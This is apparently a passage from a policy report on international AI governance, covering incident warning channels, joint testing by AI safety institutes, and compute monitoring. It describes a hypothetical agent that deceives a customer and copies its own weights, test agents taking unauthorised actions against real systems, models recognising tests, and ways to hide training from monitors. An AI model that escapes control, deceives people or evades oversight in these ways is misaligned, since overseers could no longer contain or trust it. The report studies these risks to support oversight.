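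The laws written for AI would do little that weekend. No one has died or suffered serious harm, so the incident would probably not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident. California covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and its provision on deception would not apply because the agent deceived a customer, not its developer. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models does cover a model that copies its own weights out of a company's control, but only developers that have signed the code would have to report it, and they would have five days to do so. That deadline is reasonable for reports meant to help others learn from an incident, but too slow for a warning. If the number of copies doubled every four hours, one copy would become 64 after a day and more than a billion after five days. The agent would run out of servers long before that, but by then its victims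 would have none left either.

Computer security teams would pass on the news fastest. The Indian team could contact its counterparts through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a private association that links more than 700 teams in over 100 countries, including the United States and China. German authorities would have to inform other affected EU members. Security teams contact each other even at weekends and share lists of suspicious addresses under agreed rules about who may see them. They might treat the agent as ordinary malicious software, which would be enough to start blocking it. But low-income countries have hardly any such teams, so a copy on a server there might keep running because other teams would have nobody to contact.

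The most useful tool that governments share is the UN's directory of contacts for computer security incidents, which opened in 2024. More than 100 states have named diplomatic and technical contacts in it, and UN staff send test messages to see whether they reply. The directory only lists contacts, so an official still has to decide to call, and nobody has a mandate to gather the calls and send one warning to every government. The IAEA and the WHO have staff on duty around the clock, but only for nuclear accidents and disease. The OECD, the G20 and the ITU have no such duty desk for AI. The network of AI safety institutes could help check reports, because its members could run the same model in a laboratory and see how it behaves, but they would do this during working hours, not at night or on weekends.

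The US-China channel would have a special use in keeping AI incidents from being mistaken for government attacks. If software built on a Chinese model broke into American servers, American officials might conclude that China was attacking. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that rivals who already distrust each other could easily take an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China has made the same point about AI systems that malfunction. A message from Beijing that no government was behind the break-in, along with technical help to stop the software, could prevent a bad decision.

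The channel might not carry that message. As Bessent described it, each side should send warnings about incidents involving its own models, but here the operator is Brazilian and the developer doesn't know about the incident. Brazil, India and Germany have most of the evidence but are not part of the arrangement. The Chinese government would first have to learn about the agent from someone else, probably its own security team through FIRST, and then decide that it was serious enough to report through the channel.

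### Reasons to keep quiet

The people in this example have little to hide, but usually someone has something to hide. A forum that relies on voluntary reports will therefore learn mostly about failures that don't embarrass anyone important.

Companies worry that reporting incidents will reveal trade secrets and lead to lawsuits. From a full report on a failed safeguard, competitors can learn how it worked, attackers can learn how to beat it, and injured customers can get evidence against the company. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company 4 units in lawsuits and lost business, and that staying silent costs 10 if the incident comes out. The company does better by reporting only if the chance of exposure is above 40%. If the law keeps the report confidential and out of court, and so cuts the cost of reporting to 1, the threshold falls to 10%.

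Lawmakers have begun to reduce the risks of reporting. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The United States passed a law in 2015 that protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack, although Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and then revived it for short periods. A warning also requires much less secret information than an investigation. Other governments need to know how to recognise the agent and how to stop it, but can learn the cause later. Victims keep their right to compensation under the aviation model, since they can still prove their case with other evidence.

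Reporting a problem can also hurt the country that reports it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the EU and the United States had moved to restrict travel from southern Africa. South Africa had followed the rules and lost tourists as a result. A government that reports an AI failure in its own industry could similarly see other countries ban the product. To reduce this risk, members of a forum could promise not to restrict a product over a fault its home country reported unless they can point to a remaining danger.

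Intelligence agencies create the hardest problem. A flaw that lets an AI agent break into servers is also useful to spies, and a government that learns of it from a rival may exploit it before anyone can fix it. The American government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws or keep them for its own use. China requires companies to report flaws to the state within two days, which lets its agencies see them early, and each government knows about the other's practice.

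Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary line between the two governments, limited to technical information about shared risks such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. Attacks that one side blames on the other would go through other channels. Excluding them would make the line easier to accept, but officials will often not know in the first hours whether an incident is an accident or an attack, so they would have to use the line before knowing whether the incident belonged there.

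Another disagreement is over whether reporting should be enforceable. Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for governments that fail to report, while Logogram wants no enforceable commitments. The WHO's record suggests that the choice matters less than it seems. Its rule that governments report within 24 hours was binding but carried no penalty, and officials could delay the assessment that started the clock. The WHO's right to ask governments questions was more useful. The United States and China could leave reporting voluntary and promise only to answer within a few hours when the other side asks about an incident. A government may answer falsely, but that is risky when the other has its own evidence, and a refusal to answer is also informative.

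Supporters of talks between the United States and China on loss of control of AI, such as the Center for American Progress (2026), an American think tank, think recent incidents with rogue AI systems make the talks urgent despite distrust between the two countries. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest learning from a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

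The maritime meetings between China and the United States are a less encouraging precedent than they may seem, because China has broken off contact when tension was high, which is when a warning line matters most. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

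Regular use cannot prevent that, but it shows whether the line works. After Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, American and Soviet operators began testing it every hour, sometimes by sending each other passages from books. Similar tests of the US-China AI channel would reveal no secrets and would require both governments to name the people who answer.

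## Testing AI models

A government that tests a model before release can catch some faults before they harm anyone. Testing consists of four jobs. Someone designs the test, someone runs it on the model, other governments decide whether to accept the result, and someone with authority decides how the result affects the release.

| Job | Access needed | What may have to stay secret | Time available |
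|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | A similar model to try it on, which can be an older public one | Dangerous questions, and questions that developers could train a model to pass | Months, if work starts early |
| Running it | The new model itself, with and without its safeguards | Details of the model, and tricks that defeat its safeguards | Days or weeks before release |
| Accepting the result | The tester's records, or good reason to trust the tester | Records that contain dangerous answers | None needed, if governments agree in advance |
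| Deciding about release | The result, and power over the company | Intelligence about who might misuse the model | Days |

Suppose that an American company is about to release a model that might help people make nerve agents. Chemists in several countries write the test questions. The British institute runs the test 100 times and gets three usable answers. Canada accepts the British result without repeating the work. American officials then allow the release with extra monitoring, while Canada tells its government departments not to use the model. The two governments accept the same evidence even though they disagree about the risk, so they don't need to negotiate a shared risk threshold, which standards bodies find hard to write.

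### The network of AI safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes has done more joint testing than any other forum. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). Its membership was the same in 2026. Chinese universities and research bodies launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but it is not in the network.

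After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American institute had dropped from its own name six months earlier. In February 2026 the American institute, CAISI (2026), wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The narrower mandate may have helped to keep the United States as a member.

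The members have published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later ones as of October 2026.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan for languages, United Kingdom for hacking | Singapore for data leaks and fraud, United Kingdom for hacking |
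| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Not named; some open, some closed |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, a multilingual test | Over 6,000 translated prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to defeat safeguards; two sets of hacking tasks | About 1,500 tasks for AI agents; two sets of hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Main finding | Small differences in method moved scores by several points | Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English | Agents behaved safely less often than chatbots had |

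Anyone could download nearly all the models that the members named or described. This suited the members' purpose of improving the tests, but it also let them avoid the problem of getting access to an unreleased model. The February summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), warns against treating the results as a sign that a system is unsafe or fit for release. The members have designed and run tests together but have left decisions about release to others.

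In 2026 the members moved from joint tests to written advice. They met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and keep logs. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the document as help for outside evaluators.

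### How the set-up changes the score

The first exercise is the clearest evidence that two competent laboratories can test the same model and get different results. Three institutes gave Llama the same school mathematics problems. Singapore scored it at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams then exchanged code and logs and found that their software read the model's answers differently and allowed it different amounts of reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so more than 60% of the errors it had first counted came from the set-up.

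In the reading test, the institutes chose different instructions on purpose:

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

Nobody had made a mistake, but if the test had measured a dangerous skill, and a rule had restricted any model scoring above 80, only the American result would have triggered the rule. A government looking for danger should want the highest score, because attackers will also search for the best instructions. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to get a low score. A result therefore means little unless the tester also reports how hard they tried to get a high one.

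Scoring the answers is also difficult. Thousands of prompts produce too many answers for people to read, so the institutes used a second AI model as a judge and had people check its work. In the February exercise, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would do for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needed and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer did not.

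The reviewers rated one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. That 11.4-point gap was smaller than the rate at which the judge and the reviewers disagreed in Japanese. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but the judge's most common error made models look safer than they were.

The judges did worse with agents. In July 2025 one disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The agents also did worse than the chatbots in the earlier exercise. The safest result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, while the best chatbot results had reached 99%. This comparison is only a rough guide because the members changed the models, topics and number of tasks between exercises.

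Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as harm. One February prompt tried to get the models to help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there. In Britain the copyright lasts until the end of 2035. Tests on privacy, insults or political speech would raise the same problem, but a test of nerve-agent knowledge would not.

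In the hacking tests, agents ran into bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. If an agent solved 50 tasks out of 100 and hit bugs on 40% of the rest, its true score could be anywhere from 50 to 70. Doubling the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt produced almost no extra successes. Making answers more random lowered one model's performance but hardly affected the other's. Testers cannot know beforehand which settings will matter for a new model, so UK AISI recommends trying several on a few tasks before the full test.

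### Who runs the tests

Adan and colleagues compared what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. For the July exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the countries best able to spot their errors had the least control over them.

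National income doesn't fully explain this division of work. Canada, a rich country, also has no recorded model run in any exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests in July, but the office designed no new ones. The published reports may omit some of what members did. Still, when a company updates its model, Kenya cannot find out whether the new version is better at fraud in Kiswahili unless another institute agrees to rerun the test.

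A small institute would have less trouble paying for computing power than finding skilled staff and getting permission to use models that companies have not released. One of the July hacking tests has 40 tasks, and the institutes allowed ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Testing one model in one set-up would therefore take at most a billion tokens, or 5,000 dollars at 5 dollars per million tokens. A small institute could afford that, though each change of settings would cost the same again. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work. The network could do this for downloadable models in its next round.

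One good reason for caution about spreading this work more widely is that AI agents can do damage during a test. In July 2026, UK AISI and two AI companies disclosed that agents under test had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. If one of the more experienced institutes cannot always contain the agents it tests, a new one will need help and inspection before it starts.

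### How chemical tests cross borders

The chemical industry dealt with a similar problem more than forty years ago. Companies have to show regulators that a new pesticide is safe, and governments used to ask for slightly different test methods. Governments also had reason to doubt each other's laboratories. In the 1970s, American investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which had tested hundreds of products, had faked many of its results.

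The OECD's legally binding *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires each member to accept a chemical safety study from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test methods and its rules of good laboratory practice. Each government still interprets the results for itself and decides whether to allow the chemical.

The test methods, called test guidelines, now number more than 160 and cover such things as skin irritation and how quickly a substance breaks down in soil. Experts have amended the collection almost every year. Since 2018 the OECD's chemicals committee has been able to approve changes without sending them to the organisation's Council.

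Good laboratory practice covers how people work, not what they measure. Staff write a plan before they start and record any departure from it. One named study director is responsible for the whole study. A quality team that did not take part in the study checks the work, and the laboratory stores the raw data. The OECD last revised these principles in 1997.

Each government inspects the laboratories in its own country, and every ten years inspectors from other countries examine how well it does so, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. A government with doubts about a foreign laboratory can ask the inspectors in that laboratory's country about it. If a government refuses to accept a valid study, the company can complain to the OECD's staff.

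Countries outside the OECD can join the scheme in two stages. A provisional member must accept other members' studies, but they need not accept its studies. Three experts then visit to check its inspection programme, and if they are satisfied, the OECD can invite the country to become a full member. The OECD lists seven countries that have done this (Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand), and China is not among them.

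The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemicals programme saves governments and industry about EUR 309 million a year after costs. Two thirds of the gross savings come from pesticides. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* counts 11 new pesticides a year, each of which costs EUR 21.5 million to test and goes on sale in an average of 3.5 regions, or 2.5 after the first. Companies said that without the scheme they would have to repeat 35% of the tests in each further region. The yearly saving on new pesticides is therefore 11 × EUR 21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35, or about EUR 207 million.

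The 35% comes from a survey of companies that benefit from the scheme, so it may be too high. Halving that figure would cut the pesticide saving to about EUR 103 million. But the whole programme costs EUR 8.4 million a year, so it would pay for itself even if the savings were a tenth of the estimate.

### What would carry over to AI

Good laboratory practice would carry over best from chemical testing to AI. Nearly everything that went wrong in the network's first exercise involved plans, settings and logs, which the chemical rules govern. The chemical principles have lasted since 1997 even though the test methods have changed almost every year, so a similar code for AI might also last through many generations of models.

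The rule that governments accept each other's test data but draw their own conclusions would also apply to AI. It is politically easier than agreeing on a shared threshold, and it leaves each country free to be stricter. Even a government that opposes global regulation could accept foreign test results, because it would still set its own rules.

Test methods would need much more work. A ten-year-old study of a pesticide is still useful because the molecules have not changed, but an AI company may change its model every month and keep the name. A test result applies only to the version, safeguards and tools tested. AI tests also become less reliable over time because developers may train models on the questions, and the UN's scientific panel has warned that models are getting better at recognising tests. An AI scheme would need to give each result an expiry date and require a new test when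 a company changes the model or its safeguards. It would also have to replace test methods within weeks, which a small technical committee could do only if governments did not vote on every change.

Visits to inspectors every ten years would be far too rare for AI, but there are few enough laboratories for a team to visit each one every year. The provisional stage would also be useful, because Brazil or India could accept results from the existing institutes straight away, train its own staff and then ask for an evaluation.

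The chemical scheme's biggest advantage is that it spares companies from repeating expensive tests for many governments, which is why they supported it. That advantage doesn't exist for AI yet. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Companies save nothing from mutual acceptance if nobody requires the tests. This would change quickly if requirements spread. If five governments each took a month to test every new model, one after another, they would delay its release by five months, a long time in this industry. Mutual acceptance would cut the delay to one month, so companies would have a strong reason to ask for a common scheme.

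### Who can see new models in 2026

Almost everywhere, testing a model before release requires the company's consent. Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that the American and British institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model in 2024, and that Britain seemed to be moving away from making developers hand over their models. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on what they found.

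By late 2026, private evaluators had some of the closest access to AI models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope with each of them, can remove confidential information and can ask for delays.

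Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their access may be similar, but bank examiners work for a government that can fine or close the bank, while METR can only publish its findings. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and outside the EU few laws would stop it from replacing them after an unfavorable report.

The American government has more power and tells the public less. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a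 Lawfare analysis, calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Other governments therefore know that Washington examines some models, but not what it tests for or what it would consider too dangerous.

An international body could not join either arrangement uninvited, but it could make the private agreements more useful by setting minimum terms. Adan and colleagues consider an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can choose their methods, publish without undue influence, repeat the test and continue the work over time. A forum could turn these conditions into a short checklist, add a limit on how long a company may delay a report, and publish which agreements meet it. Brazil's government has no particular reason to trust an American non-profit organisation that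 an American company selected, but it might do so if foreign inspectors had visited the organisation's laboratory.

A different gap in the American framework is that the government does not share its findings with other countries. A forum could design a one-page certificate giving the model's exact version, the date, the tests, the hours of access, whether the safeguards were on, and the result in broad bands such as "no serious help" or "some help". The American government could fill it in without releasing the test questions or answers. In return, forum members could run translated tests, since 30 days is enough time if the translators and reviewers are ready. The Americans would then learn how a model behaves in Kiswahili or Korean before its release. The UN's scientific panel, which cannot test models itself, could summarise the certificates in its yearly report.

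### Secrecy and the case for allies only

Many officials would object that tests for the worst dangers have to stay among close allies. A good test question about nerve agents can teach the reader something about them, and a record of how a tester defeated a model's safeguards shows attackers how to do the same. Test results could show criminals which model is most useful to them and show a rival government how far ahead a country is. Some nuclear questions draw on classified information, which governments share with very few others. Companies also have secrets. Even in the network's February exercise, which used models that anyone could download, the members did not reveal which company's model had scored worse.

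Members can reply that they can share methods without sharing dangerous details. In a post that UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold hazardous questions and ways of defeating safeguards. However, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which reports on the San Diego meeting, still describes what to share and what to withhold as an open question for members.

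The reply is convincing for designing tests. Testers can learn how to choose settings, write instructions and check an AI judge on harmless tasks with public models, as the network has done since 2024. The reply is weaker when governments have to accept a result. In the first exercise, three friendly institutes had to read each other's code and logs to find out why their mathematics scores differed. Doing the same for a test on nerve agents would reveal the secrets in the logs.

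The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gets around this problem by regularly sending laboratories samples whose contents it already knows, and relying only on those that keep identifying them correctly. The approved laboratories include some in the United States, Russia and China. When inspectors collect a real sample, they send parts of it to at least two approved laboratories.

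Institutes could do the same with AI. The network would send every laboratory the same downloadable model and the same harmless test, then compare the scores. Laboratories that came within, say, two points of the agreed score would qualify. In November 2024, Singapore would have failed, then passed after fixing its software. The qualified laboratories would then run the dangerous tests in private and share only the certificate. Governments would have a better reason to accept a qualified laboratory's results than they have now, though qualifying would not prove that the laboratory was honest about a secret test or as good at testing chemistry as school mathematics.

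Despite China's absence, the network can test many of the best Chinese models without asking Beijing, because their developers publish the weights. In September 2025 the American institute published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. China had little reason to accept that finding from an institute whose tasks include promoting American technology. Chinese testers cannot test the most advanced American models in the same way, because the developers keep the weights private.

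A trial using a harmless test and a public model would be a low-risk way to start, because each government would reveal only how good its testers are. Chinese and American officials would not have to show each other an unreleased model or join each other's forums. If their scores differed, their engineers would have a specific discrepancy to discuss.

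## Monitoring computing power

Testers can examine only models they know about. A government that trains a powerful model in secret won't send it to a foreign laboratory for testing, and neither will a company that wants to avoid its own regulators. Compute monitoring is meant to reveal such projects by tracking the chips and electricity they need.

Compute is easier to monitor than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings and a great deal of power. Governments can deny the best chips to someone because only a few firms make them, and operations (FLOP) can be counted. Training data, algorithms and finished models are harder to monitor because they are information that anyone can copy onto a disk. The supply of AI chips is also more concentrated than the supply of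 nuclear equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers.

Some lawmakers already use compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But regulators learn the figure from the company. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check it.

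### The size of a training run

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the EU's threshold, would need about 325,000 of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, if it lasted 90 days and the chips did useful work 40% of the time. That amounts to 3.1 million seconds of useful work, so the chips together must be capable of about 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they would draw about 450 megawatts.

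Newer chips need much less power for the same work. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's GB300 uses 2.12 kilowatts in total and does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises double these speeds, but chips reach the advertised speeds only on data containing many zeros.

| Chip and number format | Chips needed | Power |
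|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 325,000 | 450 MW |
| GB300, 16-bit | 129,000 | 273 MW |
| GB300, 8-bit | 64,000 | 136 MW |

The last row is the most realistic because most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, according to *Methodology*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI explains how it estimates the size of data centres. Epoch AI measures a site's capacity in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would match its 8-bit speed. The run needs about 162,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days.

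The largest sites are far bigger than that. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power but more computing capacity. The last column below shows how long each site would take to finish the run if it did nothing else and its chips also did useful work 40% of the time.

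| Site and chip owner | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 13 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 14 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 18 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 19 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 181 |

The Chinese figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which projects that the Horinger site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. That would cut the time it needs for the run to about 104 days. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months. A run that would have needed a very large site with 2023 chips now needs about a seventh of Colossus 2's capacity.

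A developer who wants to hide a run can also spread it over a year. It then needs only 34 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary data centres use, so inspectors would have to watch hundreds of sites instead of a few dozen.

### Declarations and how to check them

Each government would declare the location, owner and power supply of its large data centres and the number and type of chips in them, and would then report changes. If a country declares 500,000 chips in January, imports or makes 120,000 during the year and scraps 20,000, inspectors should find 600,000 in December. If they find 580,000, the government would have to explain the missing 20,000.

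Checking is easier if inspectors also know how many chips left the factories. Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips with features under 14 nanometres. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gate of a missile plant in Votkinsk from 1988 to 2001, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored one in Utah. Inspectors at a chip plant could similarly record serial numbers in a shared register before the chips went abroad.

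Registers would be most useful against smuggling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025. It had used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. At about $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,300 chips, or 3% of what the 90-day run needs.

Visits to data centres need no new technology. Inspectors can count racks and read serial numbers without seeing any AI model. Governments may still refuse visits, because an enemy could use a list of their largest data centres to choose targets for missiles or hacking. This objection is weaker for American sites than for Chinese or military ones, since anyone can already look up the biggest American sites on Epoch AI's website.

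### Finding undeclared sites

A country that cheats will leave its secret site off the list. Iraq did something similar before 1991. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha nuclear centre and confirmed that the declared material was there, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings at the centre.

Large AI data centres are hard to hide from satellites because chips produce so much heat. Epoch AI's analysts look for rows of cooling units with fans on top, backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the fans and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, which shows roughly how much power the chips use. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers with two fans each, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

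Analysts can make large errors when they misread the equipment. Epoch AI at first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooler for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. In the United States, analysts can check their estimates against the permits that local governments publish, but many countries publish no such documents.

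As a result, outsiders know much less about the rest of the world. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI had covered 96 sites, which it estimated held 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. When its list had 86 sites, only three were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The difference between the low and high estimates, 300,000 H100-equivalents, is nearly twice what the 90-day run needs.

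Satellites are better for finding big sites than for estimating their power. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site it puts at 946 megawatts might have anywhere from about 680 to 1,320. A developer could add the 136 megawatts for a secret training run to a known site without anyone noticing in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reasonably recommends such images as one of several tools for monitoring future AI agreements.

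### Working out what the chips did

Inspectors who have counted the chips still don't know whether the owner used them to train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Electricity readings give only a rough idea of how the chips were used. A data centre typically uses 60% to 80% of its capacity, so at Colossus 2 the difference between a quiet month and a busy one could be 190 megawatts, more than the whole training run would draw.

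Ansari's 2026 assessment covers 20 hardware-based tools for monitoring chips, verifying claims about them and enforcing rules. He rates how ready each one is. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready and a stronger one is not. The main ones are:

| Readiness | Tools |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, software that recognises AI training, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
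| Needs engineering work | Identity checks on cloud customers, locating chips by signal delay, a chip register |
| Needs research | Counters inside chips that record how much they compute, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve, limits on data transfer built into chips |

Software that recognises AI training has reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only on cloud systems whose operators were not trying to fool it. Even 95% accuracy produces many false alarms. If a provider runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of them AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each group, it will flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. Inspectors would have to investigate about six alarms to find one real case.

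Signal delay can show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A few dozen servers around the world could show whether a chip sold to Malaysia was still in that region. Brass and Aarne, two specialists whom Ansari cites, estimate that setting up and running the system for several years would cost under a million dollars.

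Tools that would show what a developer trained still need research. In one proposal, chips regularly save a coded fingerprint of the model as it learns. An inspector takes the records of a few chips, repeats a short piece of the training on a computer that both sides trust, and checks that the result matches. A small sample could be enough. If a developer used a seventh of the chips at Colossus 2 for a secret run, the records of 20 chips chosen at random would include at least one from that run about 95% of the time. But this works only if the records are accurate, and nobody has yet shown that they would be if the chips' owner tried to falsify them.

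How hard it is to make chips report accurately depends on who owns them. A company may try to alter the software, which current security features can largely prevent. A well-funded criminal group could attack the chip itself, for example by measuring its power use to work out secret codes. A state laboratory could physically rewire a chip, though not thousands of them. A government whose own firms make the chips could more easily have a hidden back door built into all of them. Ansari therefore thinks chips should be designed to show signs of tampering rather than to be impossible to tamper with.

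China would still distrust a counter designed by Nvidia, and American officials would distrust one made by Huawei. Publishing the design, as some engineers propose, would let both sides examine it, but they would also have to check that factories had followed it.

Ansari estimates that the research and then the replacement of older chips would take six to eight years or more. He expects chip manufacturing to remain concentrated enough for governments to insist on such features until between 2032 and 2036, so work that starts in 2027 might finish just in time. His ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further ahead. He also stresses that the tools a treaty needs most are the least ready, which is true of tools for judging what the chips did but less so of tools for counting them. Inspection and power monitoring, which he considers well suited to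 a treaty, are usable today.

### What weakens the method

Developers may no longer need one large site to train a model. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines in different continents, connected by ordinary internet lines. The machines in one project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A developer who divided the 136-megawatt run among ten sites would need less than 14 megawatts at each, far below the 100 or so at which Epoch AI begins tracking most sites. Frontier models are much larger than those the start-ups have trained, and nobody knows whether the technique will work for them. A register that tracks chips from the factory would still work if developers split training among small sites, but satellite monitoring would not.

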